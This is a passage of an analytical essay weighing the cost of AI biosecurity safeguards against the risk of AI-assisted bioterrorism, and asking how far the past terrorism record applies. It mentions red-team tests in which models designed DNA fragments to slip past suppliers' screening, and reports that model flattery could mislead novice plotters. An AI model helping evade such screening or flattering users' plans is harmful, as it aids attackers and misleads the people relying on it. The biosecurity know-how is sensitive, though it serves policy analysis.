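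Someone who cannot decide between these estimates should average them, weighting each by how likely it is to be right. Suppose there is a 5% chance that Righetti is right and a 95% chance that the true figure is a hundred times lower. The weighted average is 0.054%, just above break-even. A sceptic would have to be about 96% sure of the lower figure to reject the safeguard if it cost $1 billion a year. If it cost $10 billion a year, being 50% sure would be enough.

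This argument is a little suspect because an official could use it to defend almost any measure. When the possible loss is $22 trillion, even a slight chance that an alarming estimate is right can justify spending $1 billion. On Righetti's figures, the safeguard would pay for itself by removing 0.5% of the risk, an effect too small for any realistic test to detect. The case for a particular safeguard is therefore much stronger if someone has tested it against determined users, including those who might turn to another model.

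The threshold also moves a good deal with the other assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.05% |
| Each death valued at $3 million | 0.13% |
| 400,000 deaths instead of 2.5 million | 0.29% |
| Safeguard removes 1% of the risk | 0.46% |
| Safeguard costs $10 billion a year | 0.46% |
| Only American deaths counted | About 1.1% |

The last row assumes that Americans, who make up about 4% of the world's population, would suffer 4% of the deaths. A government that counted only the benefits to its own citizens would reject many safeguards whose worldwide benefits exceed their cost.

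### The cost to research and of delay

Much of the cost of a safeguard falls on people who mean no harm. If a biology filter wastes two hours a month for each of 100,000 researchers whose time is worth $100 an hour, the lost time costs $240 million a year. Delay can cost more. If a new model would bring benefits of $50 billion a year, holding it back for a week of extra testing costs almost $1 billion. These figures are invented, but they show that a safeguard with a small budget can cost $1 billion in total.

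The safeguard may also cause deaths by delaying vaccines or drugs. At the break-even probability, it prevents about 114 deaths a year on average. If the delays cause more deaths than that, the safeguard does more harm than good, whatever value one puts on a life. It prevents about 2,250 deaths a year on Righetti's estimate, and about 23 on an estimate a hundred times lower.

Attackers are so rare that a filter can block far more innocent people than attackers. Righetti's inputs imply that even in the AI scenario, only about five people a year worldwide would make a serious attempt. A filter that wrongly blocked 1% of 100,000 legitimate researchers would stop 1,000 of them, or 200 for every would-be attacker.

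Righetti therefore favours targeted measures, such as filters on dangerous topics and controlled access, over broad restrictions. A company can reduce the harm these measures do to research by giving vetted scientists fuller access. But biology PhDs account for about a fifth of the risk in his AI scenario, and a government scientist like Bruce Ivins would presumably have passed vetting.

Broader measures would need larger benefits to be justified. The package in the 2025 survey would be worth about $186 billion a year if the experts' medians are right and an average epidemic costs $22 trillion. But it would keep the best models closed, which would be a loss for everyone who would otherwise use or build on open ones. The benefit of closing them also depends on which other safeguards are in place, as it did with air marshals. If checks on DNA orders already stop most attackers, closing the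 models adds much less protection.

### What ten quiet years would show

A quiet decade would do little to settle which of the survey's two figures is right. If the risk is 0.3% a year, the chance of ten years without an epidemic is 97.0%. If it is 1.5%, the chance is 86.0%. The likelihood ratio is

*0.970 / 0.860 ≈ 1.13*

Someone who began with equal confidence in the two estimates would be 53% confident in the lower one after ten quiet years. They would need almost 250 quiet years to favour it by 20 to 1. Even if the alternative to Righetti's 1.05% were a hundred times lower, ten quiet years would favour it by only 1.11 to 1.

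An epidemic would be much more informative. One human-caused epidemic in a year would favour an annual risk of 1.5% over 0.3% by 5 to 1, and 1.05% over a hundredth of that by 100 to 1. But the safeguard would then come too late for the epidemic's victims, and investigators might not agree on whether anyone had caused it. The 1977 influenza pandemic probably did not begin naturally, but researchers still do not know whether it came from a failed vaccine trial or a laboratory accident.

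## Does the terrorism record apply to AI misuse?

The failed forecasts of nuclear and biological terrorism, and the failures of groups like Aum Shinrikyo, suggest that the danger of AI misuse is smaller than it looks, unless AI removes the obstacles that held those groups back.

### The case that it does

After 2001, many people assumed that a group that wanted a terrible weapon could get one. Critics see the same assumption in warnings about AI. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, pointed out that early chatbot trials covered only information and planning, which come near the start of the long chain of steps in a biological attack. They concluded that the evidence did not support the popular concerns about AI and biology, and they advised studying the whole chain. That advice is still sound. Their conclusion was fair in December 2024, but researchers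 have since tested much better models, some of them in laboratories.

Analysts have also made this prediction before. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley points out that since the 1980s they have expected one technology after another to remove the need for expertise, including DNA synthesis and the gene-editing tool CRISPR. The feared attacks didn't follow. That is a reason to doubt the same forecast about each new technology, but the technologies did make some of the work easier. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* describes how scientists in 2017 built horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from made-to-order DNA that cost about $100,000. The work can get easier for decades without any attack and still eventually become easy enough for one to happen.

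Cyberterrorism may be a closer precedent. In 2009 President Obama warned that terrorists might soon attack with "a few key strokes on the computer". Andrew Glazzard and two colleagues (CTC Sentinel, 2026) report that nobody has confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation. They argue that terrorists are quick to adopt new ways of communicating but prefer weapons that are cheap, simple and reliable. The Provisional IRA, for example, timed bombs with a Swiss gadget that reminded motorists when their parking ran out. A chatbot is also cheap and simple, so their reasoning implies that terrorists will use AI widely for ordinary attacks, as Boko Haram already has.

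Arnold and Mauroni (2026) complain in *Possible Is Not Plausible* that imaginary AI weapons distract from real ones, such as chloropicrin, a choking agent that Russia uses in Ukraine. They accept that the worries about AI may be valid, but they want a proper threat assessment before those worries draw attention away from existing threats. Their distinction between the possible and the plausible would have improved many of the forecasts made after 2001. But it can also lead people to dismiss real threats. Before the September 11 attacks, military planners dropped an exercise about an airliner hitting the Pentagon because they found it unrealistic.

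The scarcity of people who want mass death is probably the best reason to rely on the record. The United States awards nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine a year, according to Transformer, yet the anthrax letters are still its deadliest biological attack in modern times. The philosopher David Thorstad adds that writers who fear human extinction keep citing Aum as their example and get it wrong. In *Epistemics*, he uses a psychiatrist's study of the cult to show that Asahara expected his followers to survive Armageddon and rebuild the world. This makes an attack meant to kill everyone seem less likely, but not one meant to kill a million people. Thorstad also writes that the world is "replete with groups that want to kill most of humanity", which is surely an exaggeration.

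Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks*, mainly criticizes the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance that an engineered pandemic will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 1 in 30. An existential catastrophe is one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Thorstad argues that Ord needed detailed arguments because most experts doubt such claims, and that he gave few. That demand is reasonable for a claim about extinction, but safeguards need much less support, because a small chance of an epidemic far short of extinction can justify their cost.

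One reader objected that amateur biology may be far more dangerous in 2085 than it was in 2023, and that no evidence from 2023 could show this. The objection is correct, but the same argument could be used to defend any forecast about 2085, however high or low.

### The case that it does not

Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting engineered pandemics early, argues against using past attacks as the reference class. *Out-of-distribution Bioattacks* (Kaufman 2023) starts from the five deaths in the anthrax letters and ends with a future attack that could kill everyone. Kaufman expects technology to reduce the skill and money required, which would attract a different kind of attacker. Terrorists use violence for political ends, but someone who sincerely believes that the world would be better without humans would see no point in killing a hundred of them. Such a person would do nothing until a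 much larger attack became possible, and so would be missing from any record of terrorism.

This is ingenious but hard to test, because both sides expect the record to contain no such people. Righetti's estimate that 89,000 people can already make a suitable virus allows a rough check. Suppose that number has been right for five years and that nobody has tried. If seven per million capable people made an attempt each year, we would expect about three attempts over that period, and the chance of seeing none would be about 5%. Much higher rates are therefore unlikely. But the highest rate in Righetti's model is 0.3 per million, more than twenty times lower, and five years without an attempt can't distinguish that rate from zero.

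Brent and McKelvey dispute the idea that the need for skill still protects anyone. They questioned three AI models from 2024 and judged that the models gave accurate guidance on producing live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, they define knowledge as no longer tacit once somebody has put it into words. They propose dividing tacit knowledge into separate abilities and testing whether a model can explain each one.

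This would make for better tests, but the definition settles part of the dispute in advance. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that some tacit knowledge can't be put into words, and that beginners can't tell when a model's advice is wrong. Brent and McKelvey tested what the models could describe, but not whether a beginner could carry it out.

They also argue that the chemistry Anders Breivik taught himself was more complex than the work needed to grow animal viruses. Even if that is true, growing viruses is difficult in other ways. Contamination that a beginner cannot see can kill the cells, and the American and Soviet weapons programmes both sometimes had contamination problems they couldn't solve.

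Peter Bergen accepts much of the sceptics' history, and in CTC Sentinel in September 2026 he describes the earlier fears of terrorists with WMD as hype. But he thinks AI and synthetic biology will probably let terrorists create pathogens that earlier militants could not. He bases much of his case on the new AI-designed viruses and on the worries of AI industry leaders.

### The AI-designed viruses

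In August 2026, Stanford scientists announced that they had used AI to design 16 new viruses and made them in a laboratory. The viruses infect bacteria, not people, and might one day treat infections. The ability was probably about a year old by then, because the podcast host Rob Wiblin had described scientists building AI-designed viruses of this kind in September 2025. Some of those viruses outperformed their natural relatives.

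The achievement shows that AI can now produce designs that work. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) gives figures for a related task, designing proteins that attach to a chosen target. About one design in a thousand worked in 2022, and about half did in 2025. A team testing 20 designs would have had a 2% chance of finding one that worked in 2022, and would almost certainly find one now. Kaelber, who uses AI to engineer viruses for medicine, thinks these tools already let moderately skilled people change existing viruses in dangerous ways. But he does not think the tools can invent a virus from nothing, or that anyone can make one without the usual biological supplies.

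Problems other than poor design stopped the groups in the terrorism record. Aum could not grow a dangerous germ, so even a brilliant design would have been useless to it. Better design tools matter more for governments and for trained biologists with laboratories, like Bruce Ivins. The record contains hardly any such attackers, so it offers little reassurance about them.

Biology may also limit how much harm a virus can do. The epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina argues in Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026) that viruses are typically either very lethal or very contagious, but not both. Smallpox was one exception, and Transformer cites an estimate that it killed five to eight million Aztecs in 1519 and 1520.

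### Which barriers has AI lowered?

The two sides disagree less when the barriers are considered separately. The table gives a rough judgement on each barrier and a result that would change that judgement.

| Barrier | Has AI lowered it? | How much of the record still applies? | What would change this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Yes, a great deal | Little | Safeguards that reliably withhold dangerous answers, on open models too |
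| Tacit skill | Somewhat, for some tasks | Most of it, for novices with mid-2025 models | A new trial in which many novices complete the core tasks |
| Materials | Slightly for biology, hardly at all for nuclear weapons | Most for biology, nearly all for nuclear | AI that reliably gets usable DNA past suppliers' checks |
| Organisation | Probably, for people who work alone | Perhaps half | A lone beginner who completes work that used to need a team |
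| Motive | No direct sign of it | Most | A clear rise in serious attempts |

**Knowledge.** AI has helped novices outscore experts on several written tests. But few terrorist groups failed only because they lacked information. Al-Qaeda, for example, had a sketch of a nuclear bomb but no fissile material.

The Active Site trial found no clear benefit from AI in the laboratory, though a modest benefit is likely. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* stresses that delicate procedures require muscle memory and sense memory, which people learn from a mentor at the bench. The Belfer Center thinks AI can already replace some knowledge that used to take decades of experience. Both may be right, because diagnosing a failed experiment is a different skill from handling cells.

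People can also spread practical skills quickly without AI. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* reports that drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022. Drones are far easier to use than germs, but the example shows that a decade of inactivity proves little once equipment and teachers become available.

**Materials.** One test asks AI models to design pieces of DNA that would fit together properly and escape suppliers' checks for dangerous orders. According to Transformer, Anthropic reported in early 2026 that every model it tested could do one or the other, but none could reliably do both. American law did not then require suppliers to check orders, so an attacker might not have needed to evade any checks. Materials may therefore be easier to get than the terrorism record suggests, for reasons unrelated to AI.

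**Organisation.** Secrecy cut Aum's leaders off from many of their own scientists. A lone plotter can get advice from a chatbot without the risk of recruiting anyone. This has already happened in cyberattacks, as with the activist who broke into at least 14 organisations, but there is no comparable case in biology.

Using a chatbot also carries risks for a plotter. The company that runs it can read the conversation, unless the plotter uses an open model. Experts who tested recent models for Google and Anthropic found that the models' flattery and poor strategic judgement could confuse novices. A model that praises every plan could mislead a lone plotter much as Asahara's followers misled him.

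**Motive.** Glazzard and colleagues find no evidence that chatbots can automate radicalisation, which still depends heavily on other people. But people's skills affect which attacks they consider. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, fears that AI will give intelligence to "malicious (but otherwise average) people", and some of those people may have chosen guns only because they lacked the skill for a biological attack. If so, past biological attempts were rare partly because they were difficult, and attempts would become more common as AI made them easier.

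The record is therefore better evidence about how many people will try than about how many will succeed. If AI made a novice's attempt twenty times as likely to succeed and doubled the number of attempts, the expected loss would rise fortyfold. An analyst who took both numbers from the record would underestimate the loss by a factor of forty, but only by a factor of two if they took the chance of success from new trials instead.

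### Who gains from alarm, and who from calm?

Bergen believes the new warnings partly because they come from "AI industry leaders, not politicians". The idea is that a company has no reason to call its own product dangerous unless it is. How much such a warning should count depends on how likely the company would be to give it even if there were no serious danger. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is serious, and that a company would certainly warn if it were. If the company would also warn 10% of the time when there was no serious danger, the warning should raise the reader's estimate to about 53%. If it would warn 60% of the time in that case, the estimate should rise only to about 16%.

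AI companies have reasons to warn about misuse regardless of the actual risk. Warnings advertise how powerful their models are, and Jetelina suggests the latest warnings may have been hype before a stock market flotation. Strict rules might also hurt rivals that release open models. But warnings invite regulation and frighten some customers. The second calculation is probably closer to the truth than the first, so Bergen gives the source of the warnings too much weight.

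The leaders' warnings also go beyond their expertise. Bergen quotes the heads of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who said in June 2026 that some AI systems outperform virologists with PhDs on questions about laboratory procedures. Independent tests support this claim. But the companies know much less about terrorists. Anthropic has admitted to a "limited understanding of the threat actors", partly because governments keep the relevant information secret.

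A company's actions can be better evidence of what it believes than its statements. Anthropic's recent models restrict biology questions that might help with a weapon, even though this annoys paying scientists. This suggests that the company believes its warnings, though they could still be wrong.

Officials once had strong reasons to exaggerate the threat, since they would take the blame for a missed attack. Their incentives are now more mixed. Arnold and Mauroni report that the Trump administration has taken steps to shrink or close several offices that dealt with unconventional weapons, including one at the Department of Homeland Security. Officials whose offices are at risk may want to stress the threat, while those making the cuts have reason to play it down.

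Security researchers depend on funding that is easier to get when people are afraid. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom think AI meaningfully increases the risk that someone will develop a biological weapon, or will increase it within three years. This result doesn't show how large they think the increase is. The 70% could include both an expert who thinks the yearly risk has doubled from one in a million and one who thinks it has risen to 1%.

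Some early arguments for restricting AI were also poorly supported. *Propaganda or Science* checked the biological evidence cited in a policy paper that favoured banning powerful open models. It traced that evidence to an experiment without a control group and to Anthropic's statements about data that outsiders could not see. Researchers have since published proper trials, and the results do not simply match the funders' interests. In 2024 neither RAND nor OpenAI found that AI gave significant help, although alarming results would have attracted more attention.

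The sceptics have interests too, though that doesn't make them wrong. Some of Peppin's co-authors worked for Cohere and Mistral, AI companies that would have to pay for any tests the law required. Others came from universities and an independent research institute. Arnold and Mauroni want the government to rebuild the kind of expertise they have spent their careers acquiring, and to be warier of newcomers from the AI industry. Biologists who dismiss the danger may be protecting their freedom to do research.

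### Cyberattacks and epidemics

The terrorism record is mostly the wrong reference class for cyberattacks, because criminals and governments are the main attackers. Obama's warning about terrorists has not come true, but ransomware attacks have gone on for years. The record of cybercrime, which is long and grows every day, is a better starting point. Tacit skill and materials matter far less than in biological attacks, since a whole cyberattack can take place on a computer. A test in which an AI agent breaks into a practice network is therefore much closer to a real attack than any biology test is to an epidemic.

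Cybercrime records can also show within a year or two that a forecast was wrong, but biological attacks are too rare for that. Steph Batalis, a biosecurity researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history. If someone predicts that AI will double a rate of one attack a decade, and the true rate stays the same, it would typically take 80 to 100 years of records to favour the true rate over the predicted one by 20 to 1.

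Experiments can fill only part of this gap. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) warned that biological data are uncertain and vary from place to place, and that testing is falling behind the models.

Glazzard and colleagues argue that AI-assisted attacks by hostile states and criminals may be far likelier and more damaging than AI-assisted terrorism, and so deserve more money and attention. They are right about the likelihood. Whether they are right about the damage depends on the chance of a single huge epidemic, which their evidence about ordinary terrorists does not measure. A government that underestimates this risk might also not find out until an engineered epidemic begins, whereas a bank that underestimates AI fraud will see its losses rise and can tighten its checks within months.
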